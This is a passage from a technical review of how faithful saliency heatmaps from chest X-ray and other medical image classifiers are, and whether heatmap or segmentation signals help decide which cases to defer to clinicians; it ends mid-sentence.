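Poor localization is hard to interpret because the network may have used the wrong part of the image, or the heatmap may incorrectly show which part it used. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, argue against using overlap with an expert's outline to judge whether an explanation is correct, because that assumes the network used the outlined object.

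### How the tests work

Weight randomization tests whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. Researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, usually layer by layer from the output backwards, and compute the heatmap again. If it barely changes, it was probably highlighting edges in the image. Passing the test is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still be wrong about what the trained network uses.

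Researchers can also retrain the network from a different random start, or train a network of a different design on the same images, and compare the maps. If the maps differ, the saliency method may be noisy, or the two networks may reach the same answer from different evidence, in which case accurate maps should differ.

The deletion test that Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro used checks faithfulness more directly. If $x^{(t)}$ is the image with the most salient fraction $t$ of its pixels removed and $p_c$ is the score for the class, the result is the area under the curve,

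$$\text{deletion score} = \int_0^1 p_c\big(x^{(t)}\big)\, dt.$$

A low deletion score means that confidence fell quickly, as it should if the map ranked the important pixels first. Insertion restores pixels to a blank image, and a high score is better. In both tests, X-rays with missing pixels are unlike anything in the training data, so confidence may fall simply because the image is strange. One remedy is to retrain the network on the damaged images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that when researchers did this, several saliency methods performed little better than a random ranking of the pixels.

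Localization tests compare the heatmap with an expert's outline. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area they share by the total area they cover together. If the heatmap highlights a 25-square-centimetre patch containing all of a 1-square-centimetre nodule, the IoU is only 1/25, or 0.04. The hit rate is less strict, because it only requires the heatmap's hottest point to fall inside the outline.

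### Eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied several of these tests to eight saliency methods. They used one collection of 10,675 chest X-rays with outlines of pneumothorax and another of 14,863 with boxes around pneumonia. Every method failed at least one of their four criteria:

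| Method | Localizes better than the average outline | Changes when weights are random | Similar after retraining | Similar in another network design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
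| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |

The entries show the collections on which each method passed. The "average outline" is a map made by averaging all the experts' outlines in the training and validation images, so it is the same for every patient. Only XRAI, which scores whole segments of the image instead of single pixels, did better than the average outline.

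Arun and colleagues measured localization with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a map covers the outlined pixels and little else:

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on the outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

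XRAI was the best at localization, but its maps did not change enough when the network's weights were randomized. It may score well partly because it finds natural-looking segments of the chest, regardless of what the network has learned. On both collections, Grad-CAM's maps changed enough when the weights were randomized but localized no better than the average outline.

Some of the passes and failures depend on the thresholds Arun and colleagues chose. A method passed the randomization test if its maps before and after randomization were less similar than its maps of two different X-rays. Guided backpropagation passed, although Draelos and Carin cite an earlier test in which it gave convincing maps even with random weights. The threshold for passing the retraining test, a structural similarity of 0.5, is just the midpoint of the scale.

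On the pneumothorax images, Grad-CAM maps from two training runs of the same network fell short of that mark. An explanation-variability map built from an ensemble would therefore show plenty of disagreement on ordinary cases, and a hospital would need to know how much disagreement is normal before treating it as a warning.

### Heatmaps against radiologists

A Stanford-led team published a larger comparison in 2022, along with CheXlocalize, a set of X-rays with the findings outlined. They tested seven saliency methods on ten findings, including fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and implanted devices. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines on 668 X-rays, and three others independently marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark.

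All seven methods localized worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its average IoU was 24.0% below the human benchmark and its average hit rate 29.4% below. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate. Accurate classification did not guarantee good localization. For implanted devices, the classifier had an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's hottest point landed on a device only 35.5% of the time.

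Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). Radiologists often disagree about where such findings end, which probably explains this result better than Grad-CAM's accuracy does. Even for an enlarged heart, which has a clear outline, the average IoU between the two groups of radiologists was 0.72. Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the radiologists' hit rate on any finding.

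Size and shape explained much of the variation in IoU. In simple regressions, IoU was about 0.57 higher for the largest examples of a finding than for the smallest. It was about 0.43 lower for the most elongated examples than for the least elongated, and 0.26 lower for the most irregular than for the least irregular. This is partly because the heatmap's grid is too coarse to trace a thin rim of air or a small nodule. The heatmaps are therefore least accurate on findings that radiologists can easily overlook, for which help with locating them would be most valuable.

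Heatmaps also tended to be more accurate when the classifier was more confident. Across all ten findings, the rank correlation between confidence and IoU was 0.29, and for fluid around the lungs it was 0.69. A deferral system sends the least confident cases to a clinician, so the clinician would tend to receive less accurate heatmaps.

The correlation is partly a result of how it was measured, however. The researchers blanked the heatmap whenever the classifier's probability fell below a cut-off, so every finding the classifier missed had both low confidence and an IoU of zero. When they instead used the hit rate on X-rays where the finding was present, without blanking any heatmaps, confidence was related to localization for only four of the ten findings. This evidence is weaker, but it is closer to what a clinician would see.

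### Why Grad-CAM can highlight places the network did not use

Draelos and Carin traced one source of error to Grad-CAM's averaging step. Take a network whose last feature maps $A^k$ feed into a single fully connected layer. Its class score is a weighted sum over every feature map and position, plus a constant $b^c$:

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^{c,k} A_{ij}^k$$

The gradient of the score at each position is just the weight $w_{ij}^{c,k}$, so the product $w_{ij}^{c,k} A_{ij}^k$ is exactly what that position added to the score. Grad-CAM does not use this product. It averages the weights over the whole feature map and multiplies every position by the same average. Their alternative, HiResCAM, keeps the individual weights:

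$$H_{ij}^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\, A_{ij}^k, \qquad \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}^c = y^c - b^c$$

Here is an invented example with one feature map and three positions:

| | Lung | Body wall | Heart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature value | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Weight | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM (average weight 1 × value) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| HiResCAM (own weight × value) | 8 | 0 | −1 |

Grad-CAM makes the body wall the brightest place on the map, although the network did not use it. It also highlights the heart, even though the heart lowered the score. Draelos and Carin show real chest CT examples in which Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and heart for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

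Grad-CAM is less faithful than HiResCAM, but on everyday photographs its heatmaps had a slightly higher average IoU with the named objects (31.8% versus 29.1% for one network). People also judged its highlights to be more focused on the object for most classes.

HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give identical maps for many of the networks used on X-rays. Standard ResNets and DenseNets average each feature map to a single number before the final layer, so every position in a feature map has the same weight. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that the values in such a network's full map, before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones, add up to a fixed multiple of the class score minus its constant. The map therefore shows how the score is distributed across the image and is not an independent check on it.

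The guarantee also applies only to the last feature maps, where each position has already combined information from a wide area of the image. A position over the lung can respond to something at the edge of the film, and HiResCAM would still highlight the lung.

### Tests on newer networks

The 2020 and 2022 studies used convolutional networks. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use a weighting called attention to set how much each patch draws on the others. Chapagai and colleagues trained one model of each type on X-rays from a US research hospital and tested both models there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings from the Stanford benchmark, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

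Across all the findings that experts had marked, the hit rates were:

| | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network | 48.7% | 54.1% | 32.7% |
| Vision transformer | 18.8% | 36.8% | 22.4% |

Heatmap accuracy depended more on the type of finding than on the hospital. The convolutional network's maps found 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital but only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in Hanoi.

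When Chapagai and colleagues randomized the weights, both networks' maps changed completely. Grad-CAM therefore passes this test on a transformer too, which shows that passing it does little to guarantee accurate localization.

The link between confidence and localization did not hold for the transformer. On the Stanford X-rays, the convolutional network's hit rate was higher for findings it had reported (68.7%) than for marked findings in general (54.1%), as the 2022 results would suggest. The transformer's hit rate was lower for findings it had reported (15.1%) than for marked findings in general (36.8%). If a hospital showed heatmaps only for confident positive results, the heatmaps shown would be more accurate on average with the convolutional network but less accurate with the transformer.

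Grad-CAM may be poorly suited to transformers. In Chapagai and colleagues' tests, it agreed poorly with two other methods on how strongly the transformer's evidence was concentrated in the chest. Developers can also display a transformer's attention, but *CLARiTy* (2025) describes ordinary attention maps as sparse, unfocused and less reliable than class activation maps in medical images. It instead gives each disease its own learned token and makes a separate map from that token's attention.

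Poolpol and colleagues compared seven methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI. The deletion scores depended heavily on how they removed each patch (lower is better):

| How the patch was removed | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Painted black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Set to the lowest intensity in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Excluded from the attention calculation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

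The maps look almost worthless when patches are blacked out, but both clearly beat a random order under the last method, which removes a patch without adding anything artificial. Poolpol and colleagues reasonably prefer this method, though it works only for transformers. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM here, and its mathematical guarantee does not cover this kind of network. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test images, so the ranking may not hold for a more accurate one.

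Vision-language models did even worse. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) hid small patches of chest X-rays one at a time, recorded how much each changed the model's answer, and compared these effects with the attention map. For the medical model MedGemma-4B, the rank correlation was −0.10 on one dataset and 0.06 on another, so the attention on a patch was almost unrelated to its effect on the answer. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its heatmap is drawn over an X-ray that the model barely used.

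Sadanandan and Behzadan checked their method on two conventional X-ray classifiers and report that both passed, but the margin was small. The DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps had a hit rate of 37.5%, while the best maps from the MedGemma models reached 44% to 51%. In the insertion test, the DenseNet's maps beat a random order by only 0.024. The study is good evidence against trusting the MedGemma models' attention maps, but only weak evidence that conventional classifiers produce accurate maps.

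In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain tumour classifier to give matching heatmaps when an image is flipped or cropped. The maps moved toward the tumours, with the hit rate rising from 27% to 36%, but the evidence that they had become more faithful was mixed. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third faithfulness measure did not change.

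### Shortcuts and plausible maps

Heatmaps are supposed to reveal when a network relies on the wrong features of an image. Draelos and Carin mention a pneumonia classifier that relied on the metal tokens on X-rays. If one hospital has more pneumonia patients than another and uses a different token, the token predicts the diagnosis. A bright spot on the token would reveal the problem, but several things can prevent one from appearing.

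Grad-CAM's averaging can move the highlight elsewhere, and a position over the lung can carry information from the token. Many shortcuts also have no single location. Arun and colleagues give the example of portable X-ray machines, which staff use for patients who are already in hospital and so may be more likely to have pneumonia. The machine affects the look of the whole image, so a network could detect the machine's texture in the lung area, and a faithful map would then highlight the lungs.

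The tumour images that Akter and colleagues used have a known shortcut, since a network can predict the type of tumour from the anatomy and the choice of slice alone. Their original classifier was about 95% accurate on pituitary tumours, but the heatmap's hottest point fell inside the tumour for only 7% of them. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the network used other cues. A coarse heatmap of a small tumour could also give this result, but a developer would still have good reason to investigate.

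Heatmaps for wrong answers usually look normal. Chapagai and colleagues measured how concentrated each map was on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the highlighting by its share of the image. For the convolutional network, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both correct and false positive findings. A radiologist who checked only that the highlighting was in a sensible place would accept nearly all the false positives.

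Some newer methods are designed to highlight a smaller, more precise area. *Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) trains a small network on each image to find the fewest pixels that preserve the classifier's decision. Its masks have sharp edges and often follow the lesion closely. But the smallest sufficient area can leave out a shortcut that the classifier uses. If either the drain or the pocket of air is enough for the classifier to report a collapsed lung, the mask needs to show only one of them.

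The masks also raised the classifier's average confidence, from 75% to 93% on skin photographs, so it does not respond to the masked image exactly as it did to the original. Suhail and colleagues support their claims about precision mainly with example pictures and do not score the masks against experts' outlines.

### Changing the map without changing the prediction

Poolpol and colleagues also cite studies in which changes too small to see altered a saliency map. To do this without affecting the diagnosis, an attacker can search for an image $x'$ close to the original $x$ that makes this sum small:

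$$\|R(x') - R^*\|^2 + \gamma\, \|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

Here $R(x')$ is the saliency map of the altered image, $R^*$ is whatever map the attacker wants, $f$ is the network's output, and $\gamma$ controls how strictly the output must stay the same.

A small change to an image can alter a gradient map while barely changing the prediction, because the prediction depends on a function's value and the map depends on its slope. Take $f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 0.0031 changes $f$ by only about 0.0035, but the slope goes from 11 to −9. A deep network can have many such ripples. If the map must add up to the class score, an attacker who keeps the score the same cannot change the map's total, but can still move the highlighting from one place to another.

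The attacks matter more as evidence that a heatmap can change even when the model's correct prediction does not than as a practical threat. Few hospitals need to worry about someone doctoring X-rays to change a heatmap, and scanner noise is random, so it is much less likely to produce a chosen map.

### Developers' use of heatmaps, and trained detectors

Defenders of heatmaps reply that these tests apply the wrong standard, because heatmaps are mainly useful to the people building the network. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. They say explanations are not always strictly necessary, but can help people question a model, analyse its failures and check it against medical knowledge. They also distinguish between a highlighted region affecting the prediction and an expert finding it meaningful, and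 argue that clinical trust requires both.

The reply is partly convincing. A developer can look at thousands of maps and notice that many highlight the same corner of the image, even if any single map is unreliable. Bykov and colleagues' example of watermarked horses illustrates the kind of fault that maps can reveal. Draelos and Carin add that if a map is known to be faithful, low overlap between the map and the object is useful information about the network. A clinician with one patient and one map can't average out the errors this way.

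Developers can also be too easily reassured. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven heatmap methods to a chest X-ray model and concluded that the model's predictions rested on relevant anatomy and not on quirks of the dataset. But the maps came from confirmed positive cases. Maps of false positives might have looked just as sensible, as Chapagai and colleagues found with their own networks. A shortcut with no fixed location in the image also would not have stood out.

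Arun and colleagues recommend training a network specifically for localization if the aim is to show a clinician where to look. They compared the heatmaps with a U-Net, which labels each pixel, and a RetinaNet, which draws boxes, both trained on experts' markings. Every saliency method localized significantly worse than these networks. The U-Net was also more consistent when retrained, with a structural similarity of 0.976, compared with 0.643 for the best saliency method on the same images. However, the U-Net leaves large areas of each X-ray blank, which probably raises its score. On the pneumonia images, the saliency method XRAI (0.836) was more consistent than the RetinaNet (0.802).

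A detector does not explain the classifier. It might correctly outline a pocket of air while the classifier relies on the drain. This may not matter much for a deferred case, since the clinician will make the diagnosis and mainly needs to find the abnormality. The detector could even mark a lesion that the classifier did not use, which a faithful heatmap of the classifier would not show.

The main drawback of a detector is that someone has to draw each outline in its training data by hand, whereas hospitals can often extract a diagnosis from an existing radiology report. A detector can also detect only the kinds of abnormality that people have outlined, so one trained on outlines of pneumothorax would leave a lung nodule unmarked.

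## Using region-level signals to decide on review: tests on stored images

A detector trained on experts' outlines could also check the classifier. If the detector outlines one part of the lung and the classifier's heatmap highlights another, the software could defer the case to a clinician. This rule is only worth adding if it catches errors that the classifier's ordinary confidence score misses, and few studies have checked whether it does.

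### When a second signal can help

A signal that ranks cases in the same order as the score defers the same cases. Maganti and Gowda (2026), in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, point out that any strictly increasing transformation of a score leaves the deferred set and the risk-coverage curve unchanged. With two classes, for example, entropy, one minus the top score and the margin between the scores all depend only on how far the score is from 0.5, so they always pick out the same images.

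A regional signal is rarely an exact copy of the score, but it can still add nothing. Write $p$ for the score, $s$ for the regional signal and $e = 1$ for an error. If

$$\mathbb{P}(e = 1 \mid p, s) = \mathbb{P}(e = 1 \mid p),$$

then no rule that uses both can choose cases better than the best rule using $p$ alone. Suppose a hospital sorts 1,000 old X-rays by the classifier's confidence and by how well the heatmap overlaps the suspected disease:

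| Confidence | Overlap | X-rays | Errors | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Good | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| High | Poor | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Low | Good | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Low | Poor | 300 | 75 | 25% |

The overall error rate is 20% with poor overlap and 12% with good overlap, but at a given level of confidence, the error rate is the same for both. Deferring the 400 X-rays with poor overlap would catch 80 errors, while deferring 400 low-confidence X-rays would catch about 100.

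The map might still show the radiologist where to look in a deferred X-ray, which the score can't do.

### Comparing the heatmap with a mask

Zhang, Zhu and Luo (2025), in *SegX*, proposed a score called SegU (Segmentation-based Uncertainty Assessment). They train a U-Net to outline the clinically relevant region, then keep the top 5% of pixels in the classifier's heatmap. With $m^{\text{xai}}$ for those pixels and $m^{\text{seg}}$ for the outlined region, the certainty score is the intersection over union:

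$$c_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{|m^{\text{xai}} \cap m^{\text{seg}}|}{|m^{\text{xai}} \cup m^{\text{seg}}|}$$

A second version, $c_{\text{AUITC}}$, averages this over every possible cut-off for the heatmap instead of using only the top 5%.

Take an X-ray of 200 by 200 pixels, where the top 5% is 2,000 pixels, and suppose the hospital refers any case with a score below 0.15:

| Finding | Pixels in outline | Pixels in both | Pixels in either | Score | Decision |
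| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia, heatmap mostly on it | 3,000 | 1,200 | 3,800 | 0.32 | Keep |
| Pneumonia, heatmap mostly elsewhere | 3,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 0.11 | Refer |
| Small nodule, heatmap covers all of it | 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.05 | Refer |

The rule refers the second patient for the intended reason. It refers the third because the nodule is small. A 2,000-pixel heatmap cannot score more than 0.05 against a 100-pixel outline. Referring small nodules may be sensible, but for them the score measures size more than agreement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that intersection over union penalises small regions disproportionately.

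They tested SegU on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin-lesion photographs, and ChestX-Det10, which has 3,583 chest X-rays with ten kinds of finding. The average values of $c_{\text{IoU}}$ were:

| Images | Network | Heatmap | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin | ResNet | SHAP | 0.133 | 0.122 |
| Skin | ResNet | Grad-CAM | 0.112 | 0.015 |
| Skin | DenseNet | SHAP | 0.124 | 0.123 |
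| Skin | DenseNet | Grad-CAM | 0.183 | 0.092 |
| Chest | ResNet | SHAP | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| Chest | ResNet | Grad-CAM | 0.079 | 0.072 |
| Chest | DenseNet | SHAP | 0.072 | 0.055 |
| Chest | DenseNet | Grad-CAM | 0.086 | 0.025 |

The average is higher for correct predictions in every row. The two rows for ResNet on chest X-rays are probably swapped. The averages of $c_{\text{AUITC}}$ are close to those of $c_{\text{IoU}}$ everywhere else, but in these two rows they are 0.079 and 0.071 for SHAP, and 0.061 and 0.014 for Grad-CAM. If the rows are swapped, Grad-CAM separated correct from wrong predictions fairly well in all four comparisons, and SHAP hardly did.

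These averages don't show how many errors a threshold would catch. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare SegU with the classifier's own score, so their results could have arisen in the same way as those in the invented table of 1,000 X-rays. And SegU needs a heatmap for a finding that the classifier has reported. If the classifier misses a nodule that the U-Net outlines, there is no heatmap to compare with the outline, although this disagreement would be a good reason for a radiologist to look.

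SegX, the other half of the proposal, deletes any highlighting outside the U-Net's outline before the clinician sees the map. This raised the overlap with experts' outlines slightly, for example from 0.176 to 0.188 for DenseNet and Grad-CAM on skin lesions. The gain is unsurprising, because trimming pixels outside a roughly correct outline nearly always increases the overlap. Trimming also hides evidence of shortcuts. If the classifier relied on a chest drain, for example, SegX would delete the highlighting on the drain. Zhang and colleagues intend SegU to warn of such cases.

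Kantor, Boussioux and colleagues, in *Gradient-Based Localization and Spatial Attention for Confidence Measure in Fine-Grained Recognition*, a two-page abstract from the 2021 AAAI conference, describe a similar rule called Over-MAP. They compare a class activation map with an object mask from a detector, and also measure overlap with the network's attention maps. With $o(x)$ for the overlap and $\tau$ for a chosen threshold, they reject the prediction when

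$$o(x) < \tau.$$

If the detector fails to produce a mask, they set the overlap to zero, so the image is among the first to go.

Rejecting 12–18% of the images raised accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, and rejecting more added little. This is a large gain. If accuracy started at 80%, for instance, an 8-point rise from rejecting 150 of 1,000 images would mean that about 98 of the 150 had been misclassified. But the abstract is about distinguishing very similar categories and names no medical dataset. Its text also doesn't report how much accuracy would have risen if images had been rejected by a plain confidence score.

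Low overlap can also occur when a prediction is not aberrant. *A Saliency-based Clustering Framework for Identifying Aberrant Predictions* (2023) compared heatmaps with vets' boxes around fractures in a collection of 3,970 animal X-rays. It warned that a heatmap can highlight a reasonable-looking region that happens to contain no fracture, so the researchers also inspected the predictions by eye.

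### A comparison with the classifier's confidence

Chapagai and colleagues made the comparison that the SegU study lacks. They built an error detector from the classifier's confidence at the training hospital, then added their measure of how concentrated the heatmap was on the relevant part of the chest. They tested the detector on 303,768 decisions for each of two networks, across the training hospital, Stanford and Hanoi.

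The heatmap measure never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. This means that, out of about every 90 pairs of one wrong and one correct decision, the detector ranked at most one more pair correctly. With the convolutional network, the measure made the detector worse at a new hospital, because the relation between concentration and correctness that it had learned at the training hospital was reversed there.

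This is the best evidence so far on whether the position of the highlighting adds anything to the score. It is discouraging, but it doesn't rule out every regional signal. The measure comes from a single heatmap and uses a broad area of the chest, whereas SegU uses an outline of the disease itself. Salvi and colleagues found that heatmaps were more stable across dropout runs when the classification was correct, but this stability still needs the same comparison.

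### Prediction sets and diffuse heatmaps

Conformal prediction is a way of expressing doubt about a whole image. The software returns a set of classes instead of one, and the method guarantees that the set $\mathcal{C}(X)$ contains the true class $Y$ for at least a chosen share of cases:

$$\mathbb{P}(Y \in \mathcal{C}(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, coverage is 90%, which is different from the share of cases the model classifies without review. The guarantee holds on average over patients like those in the calibration data, so coverage may be lower for difficult images or at a hospital with a different scanner. A natural deferral rule is to accept sets with one class and send the other cases to a clinician, along with a shortlist.

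Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, use a version called RAPS (Regularized Adaptive Prediction Sets). It sorts the classes by softmax score, $\pi_{(1)} \ge \pi_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and gives the class $y$ at rank $k$ the value

$$S(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_{(j)}(x) + \lambda \max(0, k - k_{\text{reg}}).$$

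The second term penalises classes ranked below $k_{\text{reg}}$, which keeps the sets short. The method computes $S$ for the true class of each calibration image and takes roughly the 90th percentile of these values as the cut-off. For a new image, the set contains every class whose $S$ is at or below the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.90, $\lambda$ is zero, and the scores are 0.55 for left kidney, 0.30 for spleen and 0.10 for right kidney. The running totals are 0.55, 0.85 and 0.95, so the set contains left kidney and spleen.

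Octadion and colleagues tested this on 17,778 CT images of 11 organs. When they chose $\lambda$ to make the sets as short as possible, only 10 sets contained more than one organ, and four of those left out the correct one. They then chose $\lambda$ to keep coverage close to 90% for every set size, which produced 1,244 sets with more than one organ. When they varied the settings, this criterion always gave $\lambda = 0$, which removes the penalty.

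Their figures imply that deferring those 1,244 images, or 7% of the total, would catch about 43% of the classifier's errors. This selection uses only the softmax scores, not a heatmap.

They also measured how diffuse the Grad-CAM map was for 1,000 of the images, using its entropy. Maps with higher entropy, which are more diffuse, tended to come with smaller prediction sets (rank correlation −0.303), whereas a clinician might expect a diffuse map when the network is unsure. A rule that referred the images with the most diffuse maps would have tended to pick images that were easy for the classifier.

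The average entropy was 15.37 for sets of one organ and 15.16 for larger sets, a small difference. These values make sense if the unit is bits and the map has 224 by 224 pixels, which would make the maximum 15.61. They would then correspond to highlighting spread evenly over about 84% and 73% of the image. A map that covers the equivalent of 73% of the image is barely focused, although Octadion and colleagues interpret the result as focused attention on ambiguous anatomy. They support the anatomical part of this claim with example pictures and don't compare the maps with outlines of the organs.

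The type of organ could also explain the correlation. The classifier was nearly perfect on lungs and livers but often confused the left kidney with the right kidney or the spleen. If kidneys produce tighter heatmaps, entropy would fall as the sets grew even if entropy were unrelated to doubt about a particular kidney. The original images were only 28 by 28 pixels, and the researchers acknowledge that the low resolution may cause some of the uncertainty. The study shows that a diffuse heatmap isn't a safe sign of doubt, but it doesn't establish that a concentrated heatmap is a safe sign either.

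### Using doubt about a tumour's outline

A network that both outlines a tumour and classifies it produces a different regional signal, which is how uncertain it is about the tumour's location. If it is unsure where the tumour is, its diagnosis may also be unreliable. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) tested this on brain MRI scans in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*. Their network outlines the glioma and predicts its grade, whether the IDH gene is mutated, and whether parts of chromosomes 1 and 19 are missing (1p/19q co-deletion). Both genetic features affect treatment. They trained the network on 1,466 cases and tested it on 236 from other collections.

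One study used Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs to estimate the uncertainty at each point in a brain scan. The average uncertainty over the whole brain barely predicted the quality of the tumour outline, because most of the brain is easy background. When averaged over only the predicted tumour, uncertainty was higher for a bad outline than for a good one 95% of the time.

The same average was much less useful for finding wrong diagnoses. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues also combined it with the uncertainty of the classification in a trust score. With $u_c$ for the rescaled uncertainty of the classification, $u_o$ for that of the outline, and $L_c$ and $L_o$ for the Lift of each, the score is

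$$T = 1 - w\,u_c - (1 - w)\,u_o, \qquad w = \frac{L_c}{L_c + L_o}.$$

Lift measures how well a signal finds errors compared with chance, where 1 is no better than random. The AUCs for separating wrong from correct predictions were:

| Task | Error rate | Classification uncertainty | Outline uncertainty | Trust score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDH mutation | 18% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 10% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
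| Tumour grade | 29% | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The outline uncertainty contains some information about errors, but adding it to the classification uncertainty made almost no difference. Other measures gave similar results. The Lift rose from 3.55 to 3.98 for 1p/19q co-deletion but fell for the other two tasks.

The two uncertainties were also least correlated on this task, at 0.22, compared with 0.48 for IDH mutation and 0.53 for grade. This pattern makes sense, because a second signal should help most when it doesn't repeat the first. But the classifier made only about 24 errors on this task, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Its balanced accuracy was also only 0.56, barely better than that of a classifier that called every tumour intact.

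The weights may have limited the trust score's performance. With a classification Lift of 2, a random signal, which has a Lift of 1, would still get a third of the weight. For the actual tasks, the formula gives outline uncertainty between 38% and 43% of the weight, although it was clearly the weaker signal. Fitting the weights to errors on separate cases would be a fairer test of whether outline uncertainty adds useful information. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues suggest that future versions may need calibration for each task or a non-linear combination.

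### Reviewing part of an image

A hospital might prefer to send a clinician only the doubtful part of an image. The most relevant evidence comes from segmentation, where a reviewer can correct some pixels and leave the rest. That evidence may not apply to classification, because a radiologist who checks only the lower right lung can't confirm that the whole X-ray is normal.

*Fast whole-slide cartography in colon cancer histology using superpixels and CNN classification* (2021) comes closer to classification because its network assigns a tissue type to each small patch of a microscope slide. Leaving the uncertain patches unlabelled removed 11.8% of the wrong labels and only 0.8% of the right ones, but about 88% of the wrong labels remained.

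Maganti and Gowda propose comparing methods under a fixed review budget. If a reviewer can check a share $\beta$ of the regions, the software sends the most uncertain ones, $D_\beta$, and the result is

$$\text{error capture}(\beta) = \frac{\text{errors in } D_\beta}{\text{all errors}}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 regions are wrong, and the 200 most uncertain contain 70 of those errors. If clinicians review those 200 regions, their review will include 70% of the errors, compared with an average of 20% if they reviewed 200 regions chosen at random. The error rate in the other 800 regions is 30/800, or 3.75%, compared with 10% across all 1,000.

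They applied this to retinal blood vessels, skin lesions and bowel polyps. One of their methods was test-time augmentation, which runs the network on flipped or rotated copies of an image and measures how much the answers vary. It ranked pixel errors better than the plain probability did in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network, by a small average margin. In four of the nine, the better method by AUC was not the better one by error capture at a 20% budget, so a study that reports only AUC could lead a hospital to choose the wrong method.

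How the software grouped pixels for review mattered even more. For one network tested on polyp images, Monte Carlo dropout captured 46% of the errors with fixed blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and 80% with the highest-scoring patches, with the same predictions in both cases. In tests on retinal vessels, changing the grouping reversed the ranking of the methods in 62.9% of the settings.

Maganti and Gowda also trained a small model to predict where the segmentation would be wrong. At the 20% budget, it captured more errors than the raw uncertainty in 16 of 18 comparisons. When such a model was moved to another dataset or network, its area under the risk-coverage curve was significantly better than that of the raw uncertainty in 8 of 18 transfers and significantly worse in 7. A hospital that wants a learned rule should probably train it on its own images.

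Two people each traced the vessels in the 20 retinal test images. They disagreed on 5.3% of the pixels, nearly always within two pixels of a vessel's edge. The uncertainty scores identified the disputed pixels reasonably well, with an AUC of about 0.81. But among those pixels, every method was close to chance at identifying the network's errors.

Where two observers disagree about whether a pixel is vessel, the network must match one of them and contradict the other. Every error by the first observer's standard is correct by the second's, so an AUC of $a$ for detecting errors against one observer becomes $1 - a$ against the other. A value near 0.5 favours neither observer, so it is less of a failure than it sounds. The uncertainty can direct a reviewer to the disputed edge, but the reviewer will face the same ambiguity, and a review budget that counts every reviewed pixel as corrected will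 overstate the benefit.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeferredSeg*, apply learning to defer to each pixel. Their network produces a routing score $f_j$ for itself ($j = 0$) and for each available expert ($j = 1, \dots, J$), and the highest score at pixel $i$ decides whose label to use:

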